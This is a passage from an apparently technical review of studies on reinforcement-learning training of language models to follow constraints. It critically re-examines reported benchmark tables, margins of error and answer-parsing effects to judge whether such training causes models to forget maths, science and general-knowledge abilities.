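| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench | 26.2 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 83.4 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFBench | 29.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

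HiR improved all six scores. By the unpaired error formula given earlier, the 95% intervals exclude zero for every gain except those of Qwen3-4B on IFEval, where it had little room to improve, and Llama on IFBench. The IFBench gains are more informative. The Llama model's score on MulDimIF rose from 35.8 to 84.9, but the makers of that benchmark also supplied part of the training data, so the gain probably reflects training on similar data as much as general skill.

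These gains matter for the question of forgetting because a model that had barely changed would keep its mathematics anyway. The training clearly took effect, at least in Llama and Qwen2.5. Plain RL also produced more than half of HiR's gain in five of the six rows, so much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on these instructions and did not depend on replay.

### The out-of-domain scores

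Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step on the tests outside the training task. The models had to put their final answer in a box on MATH-500. For GPQA and MMLU-Pro, they had to give the letter of their choice on the last line in a fixed format. Answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

The original table has no error bars. The last column below adds a 95% margin of error for each change, calculated with the unpaired formula and the full size of each test.

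| Model | Test | Before | After HiR | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 47.8 | 49.0 | +1.2 | ±6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPQA | 30.8 | 29.5 | −1.3 | ±6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro | 34.9 | 37.7 | +2.8 | ±1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 0.0 | ±5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 36.4 | 35.9 | −0.5 | ±6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 56.8 | +0.5 | ±1.3 |
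| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 86.8 | 88.2 | +1.4 | ±4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 61.8 | 62.1 | +0.3 | ±6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 69.6 | 67.2 | −2.4 | ±1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that HiR preserved general reasoning, with no significant drop, and that the small gains are ordinary variation. This is a fair description of the mathematics and science results. Every change there is well within its margin of error, and the largest, Qwen3-4B's 1.4 points on MATH-500, amounts to seven questions.

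The margins are also too wide to rule out real losses. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 did not change, but that result is compatible with a true loss of five points. Averaged across the three models, the change is +0.9 points on MATH-500 and −0.5 on GPQA, with somewhat narrower margins of about 3.0 and 3.6 points if we treat the models as independent. A collapse in mathematics or science is therefore very unlikely, but a loss of a point or two in either remains possible.

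The MMLU-Pro results do not fit the description. Llama's rise is 4.5 standard errors and Qwen3-4B's fall is 4.0. With nine comparisons, a large difference is more likely to appear by chance, but even a strict correction (dividing the 5% error rate by nine) raises the threshold only from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.8. For the reasons Miller gives, the unpaired formula probably also overstates the noise, since both models answered the same questions and each score averages five evaluations.

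This calculation assumes that the models were tested on all of MMLU-Pro. On a random 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B's fall would be only 1.2 standard errors, small enough to ignore. The paper's appendix describes MMLU-Pro with all 12,032 questions and mentions no subset, so it is natural to assume the full test was used. If so, Qwen3-4B got about 290 fewer questions right after training, and Llama got about 340 more.

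Averaging the three tests hides this. By Chen and colleagues' method, the average drop is −0.9 points for Llama, 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and +0.2 for Qwen3-4B. The last figure looks like almost perfect retention because small, uncertain gains on two short tests offset most of the loss on a long test, which is measured much more precisely.

### Doubts about the MMLU-Pro changes

A difference too large to be sampling error can still come from measuring the two scores in different ways. This may have happened with the Qwen models, because several of their "before" scores match figures the developer had already published. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5-7B the same scores of 56.3 on MMLU-Pro and 36.4 on GPQA. For Qwen3-4B, Qwen lists the same scores of 69.6 on MMLU-Pro and 83.4 on IFEval.

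Zhang and colleagues may have copied these numbers instead of running the starting models themselves, but the evidence is mixed. Their appendix lists the prompts for testing the starting models, which suggests that they did run them. Two other scores differ from the developer's. Qwen3-4B has 61.8 on GPQA against a published 62.0, and Qwen2.5-7B has 72.6 on IFEval against 71.2. They may have measured some scores and copied others.

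If the 69.6 is a copied score, the 2.4-point fall compares scores from Qwen's test set-up and a different one. The length limits probably differed. According to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507*, a copy of the model's documentation, Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens of output, four times what Zhang and colleagues allowed. An answer cut off before its last line has no letter to score. If the scoring program marks such answers wrong, and the model would otherwise have got the usual share of them right, cutting off 3.4% of answers would lower the score from 69.6 to 67.2.

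If both scores come from the same set-up, the length limit is a weaker explanation, because it would have affected the model before training too. For the limit to explain the difference, training would have had to make the answers longer. Zhang and colleagues found that responses did not grow longer during training, but they measured this on the training instructions, not on exam questions.

An independent measurement shows that the test set-up can matter this much. Design for Online's *Qwen3 4B 2507 Instruct* reproduces results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the model scores 67.2% on MMLU-Pro without any HiR training. Zhang and colleagues report the same score after training. The match is surely a coincidence, and this is a second-hand source, but two testers apparently got scores 2.4 points apart from the same unmodified model. Qwen3-4B's fall is therefore weak evidence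 of forgetting. Qwen2.5-7B's scores barely changed, but if its starting scores came from elsewhere, training could still have caused a small loss or gain.

Llama's MMLU-Pro score may have risen for a different reason, which is that training made the model better at following the prompt's format instructions. Llama also improved most on IFEval. Suppose the untrained model picked the right answer as often as the trained one but left out the required last line in about 7% of its answers, and the scoring program marked those wrong. Its score would be 0.93 × 37.7, or about 35, which is roughly where it started. The GPQA prompt requires the same format, so better formatting should have added about two points there too. The GPQA score instead fell by 1.3 points, but with a margin of six points, this is only weak evidence against the explanation. Counting the answers without a readable letter before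 and after training would test this explanation directly.

Another possibility is that training made Llama better at reasoning, for example by teaching it to keep track of several requirements at once. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the table leaves out

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models kept their abilities because the training data are robust and because HiR steers the model towards the user's intent without damaging its general reasoning. The out-of-domain table cannot test either claim, however accurate its scores, because it compares HiR only with the starting models and not with models trained another way.

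From each of the three starting points, Zhang and colleagues also trained one model with SFT on answers from GPT-5, one with direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), and two with plain reinforcement learning under different rewards. They tested all twelve on seven instruction-following benchmarks but did not report their MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores, so readers can't tell whether replay made any difference to those scores. If plain reinforcement learning preserves mathematical ability as well as HiR does, replay adds no benefit there, and if SFT does too, reinforcement learning may not add any either.

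Even if there had been an SFT row, a good score would not have shown that SFT is safe in general, because the run made too few small updates to cause much forgetting. Each SFT update used 2,048 examples (16 on each of 8 processors, accumulated over 16 rounds), so five passes through 16,969 examples took only about 40 updates. The reinforcement learning runs updated the model after every 64 prompts, or roughly 1,300 times in five passes. Both used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, of one in a million.

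The KL penalty is unlikely to explain the retention. Its coefficient is 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 from the starting model would subtract only 0.01 from an objective in which a successful answer earns 1. Zhang and colleagues also treat the term as minor in their derivation. On-policy data, small steps, and instructions that resemble what the models had seen in post-training remain plausible explanations, but this experiment did not vary any of them while measuring mathematics or general knowledge.

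The five evaluations per score also don't measure the variation between training runs. A second run might have changed the MMLU-Pro score by a different amount, or in the other direction.

### Where the weights changed

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the trained models. For each group of weights $W$ they calculated the relative change

$$\frac{|W_{\text{init}} - W_{\text{HiR}}|}{|W_{\text{init}}|}$$

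and found the largest changes in the value modules of self-attention, spread evenly over the layers of the network.

Self-attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed with three separate sets of weights. Stacking these lists into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

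where $d$ is the length of a key and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. Queries and keys determine how much attention each token gets, and values determine what information it passes on.

Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that HiR mainly improves how the model attends to its input. The formula suggests a slightly different reading, in which a change mostly in the value weights would most directly affect what the model extracts from a phrase such as "no commas", and less how strongly it attends to the phrase. The two are connected, because a changed value in one layer alters the queries and keys in the next. They also show examples in which the trained model gives more attention to constraint words such as "capital letters" and less to words like "me". These examples fit their interpretation, but a few selected prompts cannot establish how common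 the pattern is.

The measure can also mislead because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, tends to move all weights by similar amounts at each step, whatever their starting size. A module whose weights start out small will then show a large relative change even if they moved no further than those of other modules. Comparing HiR with plain reinforcement learning on the same measure would show whether the pattern is related to replay.

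The more useful finding for understanding forgetting is that the changes were even across layers, which counts against the idea that mathematics survived because training altered only a few of them. It does not show whether the changes were too small to disturb other abilities or affected different ones, since the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. A more direct test would be to put the original value weights back into the trained model and repeat all the benchmarks. If the IFBench gains disappeared and MMLU-Pro returned to its old level, the same weights would be responsible for both.

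## VerIF: a case where maths and reading scores mostly rose

Better formatting could explain why Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU-Pro score rose after constraint training, but that rise was less than three points. Peng, Qi and colleagues reported a much larger one in *VerIF* (June 2025). They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to follow constraints, then tested them on mathematics, reading, reasoning and general knowledge. Eight of the ten scores rose, and one of them, on a set of reasoning puzzles, rose by half.

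### The reward and the training

VerIF divides the constraints in an instruction into two sets. A short Python program checks the hard ones, which cover length, keywords and simple matters of format. The soft ones go to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that works through the answer step by step before giving a verdict. Each check produces a single 0 or 1 for its whole set, and the reward is the average:

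$$r = \frac{H + S}{2},$$

where $H$ is 1 only if the answer meets every hard constraint, and $S$ is 1 only if the judge finds that it meets every soft one. The bicycle advertisement that reads like a parts catalogue gets 1/2, because it passes on length and keyword and fails on tone. A cheerful advertisement that runs to 90 words and never mentions gears also gets 1/2. This is coarser than giving credit for each constraint, but a prompt still provides a training signal when no answer in the group passes both checks, as long as some pass one and others pass neither.

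Peng and colleagues chose this division after a preliminary test in which a checker had to pick the better of two responses. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code alone picked correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B alone 31.5%. For soft constraints, code picked correctly 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Using code for hard constraints and QwQ-32B for soft ones gave 61.3% and 48.1%. Ties presumably counted as errors, which would explain why some scores were far below 50%.

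The training data began as 25,000 instructions from four public collections, each with an existing response. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model listed constraints that each response already satisfied, such as a particular tone, and a script added length limits based on the response's length. Because the constraints were derived from an existing response, at least one answer should meet them all, so few of the requests are impossible. Peng and colleagues then dropped instructions with fewer than two constraints, which left about 22,000 with an average of 6.2 constraints each. More than three quarters of the constraints were soft. As in the hindsight replay experiment, the reward covers only the constraints.

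VerIF used GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, with a learning rate of 1e-6 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and kept the one with the best IFEval score, which usually came within the first 200 steps. By then the model had seen at most 6,400 prompts, less than a third of the data. Choosing the copy by its IFEval score slightly inflates the IFEval gains, and the short training limited how much the model could forget.

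Both starting models had been through supervised fine-tuning only. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on reasoning written by its much larger R1, so the distilled model writes a long train of thought before its answer. *Tulu 3* lists three post-training checkpoints, starting with Tülu 3 SFT, followed by one trained with DPO on preference pairs and one trained with RLVR. On the strict prompt-level version of IFEval, VerIF raised R1-Distill from 59.9 to 75.6 and Tülu 3 SFT from 68.4 to 84.5. The finished Tülu 3 scored 79.7, lower than Tülu 3 SFT after VerIF.

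### The general benchmarks

Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level mathematics problems. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of objects that people swap. The last column gives scores for the finished Tülu 3, which Peng and colleagues tested but did not train.

| Test | R1-Distill before | After VerIF | Tülu 3 SFT before | After VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
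| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 88.4 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 35.0 | 33.6 | 11.4 | 12.4 | 14.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 54.3 | 54.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.5 | 32.2 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 74.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 | 59.5 | 69.4 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the training left general abilities intact and improved some of them. The table supports the first claim fairly well. Both falls are small enough that they could be noise. R1-Distill lost 1.4 points on Omni-MATH, where the margin of error is about 2.0 if the evaluation used all 4,428 problems, and Tülu lost 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro, where the margin is 1.2. MMLU-Pro has enough questions that a two-point loss in either model would probably have shown up.

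GSM8K scores rose by 3.0 and 4.6 points, against unpaired margins of 2.4 and 3.0, so these are probably real differences. The DROP rises are borderline. R1-Distill's 10.7-point change on BBH is far outside sampling error, and would still be with a sample of 250 questions. However, each result comes from a single training run.

Maths and reading scores could rise after training on word limits and tone because the scoring program can parse the model's answers more easily. The starting model's post-training may also have been incomplete, so that almost any sensible further training would help. Or the skill of satisfying several constraints at once might transfer to maths and reading. All three explanations could be true, and they may apply to different tests.

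### Why R1-Distill gained on BBH

The starting BBH score of 21.5% is oddly low. Several BBH tasks are yes-or-no questions and many others offer a short list of options, so random guessing would score about the same. It is hard to believe that a model that solves 87% of GSM8K problems reasons so poorly.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the same untrained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a BBH score of 73.5, which is 52 points higher than the VerIF team's score. The two teams' IFEval scores for the model are close, at 59.6 and 59.9, so they were very likely testing the same model in working order. Ai2 used a flexible set of patterns to find the BBH answers in the model's text.

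Suppose the model really gets 73.5% of the puzzles right, and Peng and colleagues' scoring program marks an answer wrong when it can't find it. A score of 21.5 then means the program found about 29% of the answers, and a score of 32.2 means it found about 44%. If training made the model somewhat more likely to state its answer in the expected form, that would produce the whole gain without the model solving any more puzzles. After training, the model still scores more than 40 points below what Ai2 measured without the training.

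Tülu 3 SFT started with a BBH score of 67.4, close to the 67.9 in Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT*, so the scoring program evidently read most of its answers correctly. The same training on the same instructions raised that score by only half a point. If learning to follow constraints improved this sort of reasoning in general, Tülu should have gained more.

An error of this size has also occurred on this benchmark before. In the card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, Ai2 listed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 21.7 on BBH and noted that a later version of the paper had fixed evaluations that raised such models' scores. A later card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*, lists the same model at 70.2. Peng and colleagues scored it at 71.8, so their program could read that model's answers.

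The two measurements of R1-Distill differ in sampling as well as answer parsing. Ai2 sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed 32,768 tokens, while Peng and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which can send a reasoning model into loops. Both teams removed the model's reasoning before scoring, so if the model reached the token limit while still reasoning, there would be no answer to grade, and training that shortened the reasoning would raise the score. But a tight limit should have hurt performance on olympiad problems too, and 35.0 on Omni-MATH seems too high for a model that is constantly cut off. Scores also vary greatly with the set-up. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports 20.2% on BBH for the same model, but also 38.5% on GSM8K, where Peng and colleagues measured 87.0%.

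The BBH jump is therefore best explained by formatting or some other failure to give a readable answer, so it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that constraint training improves reasoning.

### How to settle it

The direct check is to take the answers the model wrote before and after training and grade them again with a more lenient parser. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu scored each set of answers with extractors copied from public evaluation code, then with a single extractor that accepts a stated answer either inside the mathematical box these models often use or in ordinary text. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain under the public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the gain under the lenient one, the part due to format is

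$$D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}.$$

On 500 school science questions, training raised the score by 30.6 points when measured with one public extractor, but by 9.8 points when the lenient extractor was used on the same answers. The other 20.8 points came from answer format, because the untrained model had often written something like "The correct answer is B" and the public extractor read only boxed answers. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The figure was 77% when Lyu replaced the lenient extractor with language models that read the answers.

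These percentages do not carry over to VerIF, because Lyu's models were base models trained on mathematics, the BBH result was too unstable to report, and format explained only about 2% of the gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models. But the procedure would work on VerIF without new training, because Peng and colleagues released their models. If formatting explains the BBH jump, the lenient parser should raise the untrained model's score to about 70 and remove most of the 10.7-point gain, whereas the gain should remain if the model learned to reason better.

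The lenient parser should also be checked against a sample of answers read by hand. In a pilot with a Llama model, Lyu's extractor measured a 19-point loss because training had moved answers to places it didn't search. No parser can recover an answer that the model never reached, so the test should also count unfinished answers and repeat those questions with a higher token limit.

### The smaller gains

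Formatting is a less obvious explanation for GSM8K. In Lyu's data, about 96% of the readable answers to mathematics questions were already in the box before training, so formatting had almost no room to improve. Tülu 3 SFT also had plenty of room to improve in other ways. In Ai2's tests, its GSM8K score rose from 76.2 to 84.3 with DPO and to 87.6 with the final RLVR stage. Formatting probably explains little of that rise, because the prompts contained eight worked examples showing how to present an answer.

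On all five tests in the table, VerIF moved Tülu 3 SFT's scores in the same direction as the rest of Ai2's recipe, including the tiny fall on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, it closed almost half the gap to the finished model. This would be expected if Tülu 3 SFT was simply unfinished, but Ai2's later stages used different data, and the similar results don't prove a common cause. The change in chat quality is also consistent with this explanation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, VerIF raised Tülu 3 SFT's score from 7.9 to 22.0, while the finished Tülu 3 scores 39.9. R1-Distill's score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. By contrast, the fully post-trained instruct models in the hindsight replay experiment showed no clear change in mathematics.

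The difference in DROP scores may be partly due to answer style, as it was for InstructGPT. Peng and colleagues found an 11-point gap between Tülu 3 SFT and the finished model, while Ai2, which included three worked examples in the prompt, found a gap of 1.3 points.

Real transfer is the hardest explanation to support. A model that had become better at mathematics overall should improve on Omni-MATH as well as GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH one model gained a point and the other lost slightly more than that. The training was also short. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. In a short run, its accuracy under a strict grader, which required the right answer in the trained format, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of answers in that format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy under a lenient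 grader changed much less, and rose clearly, from 30.0% to 40.8%, only after a further 2,000 steps. Given that gain from 2,000 steps of mathematics, 200 steps of training on tone and word limits would not be expected to improve mathematical ability much.

Some experiments find gains that better formatting doesn't explain. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, greatly improved a small model's MATH-500 score. In ordinary training, however, accuracy kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), rewarding format alone brought mostly small gains, and rewarding the model's confidence in its answer generally did better. Both experiments used reasoning problems for training, so they show that reinforcement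 learning can improve reasoning, but not that constraint training does.

### Does reinforcement learning protect old abilities?

Peng and colleagues attribute their results to a difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. They think SFT makes a model memorise patterns from its training data and leaves it prone to forgetting, while reinforcement learning strengthens the best patterns the model has already learned, so it is likely to forget less.

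They have some evidence that the models could already do the task. Before training, they let each model try every IFEval prompt up to 64 times and counted a prompt as solved if any attempt passed. The success rate on this measure, called pass@64, was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt, so there were correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Du and colleagues found the same in mathematics. On 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, the model from before training solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts.

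This makes it plausible that VerIF taught the models little that was new. Such training could still weaken old abilities, because making some familiar answers more likely makes others less likely, possibly including habits needed for mathematics problems. The explanation also fits level scores better than rising ones.

Testing this explanation requires a model trained by SFT on the same instructions, and the general-ability table doesn't include one. The finished Tülu 3 can't serve as a substitute because Ai2 trained it on different data with different methods. The version that Peng and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 has the same table and explanation. They already had most of what the comparison required, because every instruction in their data came from a response that was supposed to satisfy its constraints.

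## Training runs that add maths and science problems to the instructions

In the hindsight replay and VerIF experiments, the reward covered only the constraints, so the later scores reflect constraint training alone. Other researchers add mathematics and science problems to the training data and reward correct answers to them. If a model trained this way keeps its maths score, constraint training may have been harmless, or it may have done damage that the maths problems repaired. Ignoring any interaction between the two kinds of data, the reported change is a sum:

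$$\Delta_{\text{reported}} = \Delta_{\text{instructions}} + \Delta_{\text{problems}}.$$

When a training run mixes maths and science problems with instructions, a reported change of zero in reasoning scores could mean that neither kind of data had an effect, or that the two effects cancelled out. For example, the instructions could have lowered the score by 4 points while the problems raised it by 4. Testing only the finished model can't show which happened.

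### Building up constraints one at a time

Two papers from the same team have this problem, and both use the same training data. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, August 2025) deals with reasoning models. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, October 2025) extends the method to ordinary instruct models.

The researchers began with 3,000 simple requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose five constraints for each. The training set contains versions of each request with one to five constraints. For the bicycle advertisement, the first version might only set a limit of 60 words, the second would also require the word "gears", and the third would add the cheerful tone. A small model can often satisfy the shorter versions, so it receives useful rewards before it can satisfy all five constraints.

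The same series of requests provides training data for a constraint checker. Programs check the hard constraints. For the soft ones, the researchers train a small model $f(o, c)$ to estimate the probability that answer $o$ meets constraint $c$, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\big(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\big)\Big].$$

Here $o_k$ answers the version with the first $k$ constraints, and $o_{k-1}$ answers the version without $c_k$. The procedure labels the third advertisement cheerful and the second not cheerful without anyone having to read them. Some labels will be wrong, because a model may write cheerfully without being asked. But in a check of 50 groups of answers, the order implied by the labels agreed closely with human rankings.

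The reward for an instruction is the average score across its constraints, where the score for each soft constraint is the checker's probability. A maths or science problem earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The data contain 13,570 instructions, 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions, so nearly a third of the examples directly reward abilities that the general tests measure. Ren and colleagues added the problems to maintain those abilities, much as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training.

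### Scores after training on the mixture

The October paper shows its general results in a chart, while the August paper gives a table for two models. One of these models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is very likely the same trained model in both papers, because its scores match on all six instruction-following tests the papers share.

The other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an extra stage before reinforcement learning, in which the researchers fine-tuned it on instruction-following examples with written reasoning. In the table, AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year for strong high-school students, BBEH is a harder successor to the BBH puzzles, and FOLIO tests logical deduction.

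| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original → fine-tuned → after RL | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 → 8.9 → 8.2 | 51.2 → 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.6 → 6.0 → 5.2 | 38.7 → 36.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 → 33.8 → 34.9 | 49.1 → 50.0 |
| BBEH | 44.5 → 45.0 → 48.5 | 47.5 → 48.0 |
| FOLIO | 57.6 → 64.5 → 62.1 | 69.5 → 71.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.9 → 51.4 → 52.7 | 56.1 → 56.2 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that general abilities held up and improved on some tests, such as FOLIO and MMLU-Pro. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the whole FOLIO gain came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then lowered the score by 2.4 points. R1-Distill's MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Its FOLIO score rose by 2.4 points during reinforcement learning, but the margin of error would be about 3.4 points even on all of FOLIO's roughly 1,400 examples.

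Maths scores fell slightly in all four comparisons during reinforcement learning, although more than a fifth of the training examples were maths problems. The largest fall, 2.7 points, could be due to chance. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each AIME problem, and random variation between answers alone gives a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points.

In the October paper, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some general scores fell. Their explanation is that instruction following and reasoning are distinct capabilities, and that "fine-tuning to enhance one often comes at the expense of the other". These small changes only weakly support that view. The August paper points out that instruct models tend to follow constraints better, while reasoning models solve more maths problems. But these models differ in much of their training, so the comparison doesn't show that improving one skill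 damages the other.

R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model, declined more clearly in writing, which the added problems did not cover. Its WritingBench score fell from 7.6 to 7.1. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had already trained extensively on writing and that further training interfered with it. The other five models improved by 0.1 to 0.3 on the same test.

### Instructions alone, mixed data and merged weights

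*To Mix or To Merge* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens without the added problems. The researchers first fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-4B on 14 million examples, including large amounts of mathematics, code and science. From that starting point, they used GRPO to train five separate models, one each for mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They trained a sixth model on all five kinds of data at once. The instruction data were 16,575 requests with constraints that a program could check.

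They also combined the five separate models without further training. The method in the table, Ties-merging, takes each model's changes to the shared starting weights and discards the small ones. It then chooses one direction, up or down, for each weight and combines the changes in that direction. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard expert questions, and BFCL tests the use of software tools.

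| Test | Before RL | Instructions only | Five kinds mixed | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 67.8 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 60.5 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 60.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.7 | 49.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 60.7 | 61.7 |
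| IFEval | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 54.8 |

Training on instructions alone lowered none of the other scores and raised the AIME 2024 score by almost 12 points. This is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between reasoning and following instructions.

It is less clear that the model became better at mathematics. Instruction training raised the AIME 2024 score more than training on science (to 64.7) or coding (to 61.6), which is odd if the gain came from practice in reasoning. The model may instead have learned to finish its answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that small and medium-sized models left 15 to 20% of AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens after supervised fine-tuning. Constraint training discourages unfinished answers because they usually fail their constraints too. If 17% of the Qwen model's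 answers had been unfinished and training fixed them all, its score would rise from 56 to about 68, provided that it solved those problems as often as the rest. This estimate is optimistic because models tend to run out of space on hard problems, but unfinished answers could still explain much of the gain.

Adding the other four kinds of data raised maths scores much further, as expected from a mixture that included 22,056 maths problems. Instructions made up about 19% of the mixture, so the mixed model was trained on roughly 24,000 instruction prompts over 1,000 updates, compared with 51,000 over 400 updates for the instruction-only model. The mixed model still scored slightly higher on both IFEval and IFBench. Adding reasoning problems therefore did not weaken instruction following, at least in a run of this length.

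Merging did about as well as mixing overall, but mixing took 64% of the computing time needed to train the five models separately. Merging also lost some of the instruction-only model's gain on IFBench. Merging only the coding and instruction models gave a score 5.7 points below the coding model's on LiveCodeBench v5 but 0.6 points above it on v6, so the evidence of interference is inconsistent.

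The mixed model became much worse at judging its own answers, an ability that the nine benchmarks don't measure. Wang, Long and colleagues asked each model to judge its answers after reading the full reasoning behind them. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 79.0 after instruction training, 82.3 for the merged model and 58.1 for the mixed one. The mixed run was two and a half times as long as the others, so the longer training may have caused the drop instead of the mixture. Either way, rewarding correct answers to maths problems did not protect the model's ability to check a solution.

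### Instruction training as one stage of several

Developers can also train on one kind of task at a time. Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia trained two 8-billion-parameter models and one 14-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF, then separate stages for instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They tested the models after every stage, so the scores before and after the instruction stage show the effect of training on instructions without added maths problems.

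One 8-billion-parameter model can answer with or without written reasoning. Its instruction stage lasted about 3,000 updates and used only the mode without reasoning. All its scores below except IFEval come from the reasoning mode. The other two models always reason and had about 800 updates. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The table gives scores before the instruction stage, after it, and at the end of training. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge the quality of answers to users' requests.

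| Test | 8B, always reasons | 8B, two modes | 14B, always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 45.5 → 83.3 → 83.7 | 50.1 → 90.4 → 90.2 | 56.2 → 81.3 → 81.9 |
| IFBench | 23.9 → 42.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 40.5 → 40.8 | 25.6 → 40.4 → 41.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.4 → 85.6 → 88.8 | 86.1 → 86.2 → 89.5 | 88.4 → 89.2 → 89.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 75.1 → 72.3 → 81.4 | 75.0 → 75.2 → 80.1 | 81.8 → 82.3 → 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 70.3 → 69.0 → 74.5 | 70.2 → 70.2 → 74.3 | 75.2 → 75.3 → 77.5 |
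| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 → 65.2 → 66.7 | 66.8 → 66.1 → 66.5 | 71.3 → 70.1 → 69.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.2 → 74.8 → 75.5 | 77.8 → 74.5 → 75.7 | 77.7 → 76.4 → 77.0 |
| MMLU | 83.9 → 83.8 → 84.0 | 83.1 → 83.4 → 83.7 | 85.2 → 85.0 → 85.1 |
| ArenaHard | 89.9 → 86.3 → 85.8 | 90.1 → 88.0 → 87.9 | 93.1 → 90.2 → 89.5 |

Instruction following improved greatly, partly because RLHF had just damaged it. In the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons, RLHF had lowered the IFEval score from 66.3 to 45.5. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to overlapping prompts and to a reward model that gave higher scores to qualities at odds with strict constraints. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause forgetting when two rewards conflict.

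Maths and coding scores barely changed during the instruction stage in two of the models and fell by one to three points in the third. All three models later exceeded their earlier scores. Running the maths stage directly after RLHF, without the instruction stage, gave very similar results. Any damage to maths scores was therefore temporary, at least when maths training followed.

On MMLU-Pro, all three models lost more than the margin of error, about 1.1 points on the full test. Wang, Lee and colleagues write that later stages fully reversed most of the losses on reasoning tests, but every model finished below its earlier scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Only the two-mode model's remaining shortfall on MMLU-Pro, 2.1 points, is larger than the margin.

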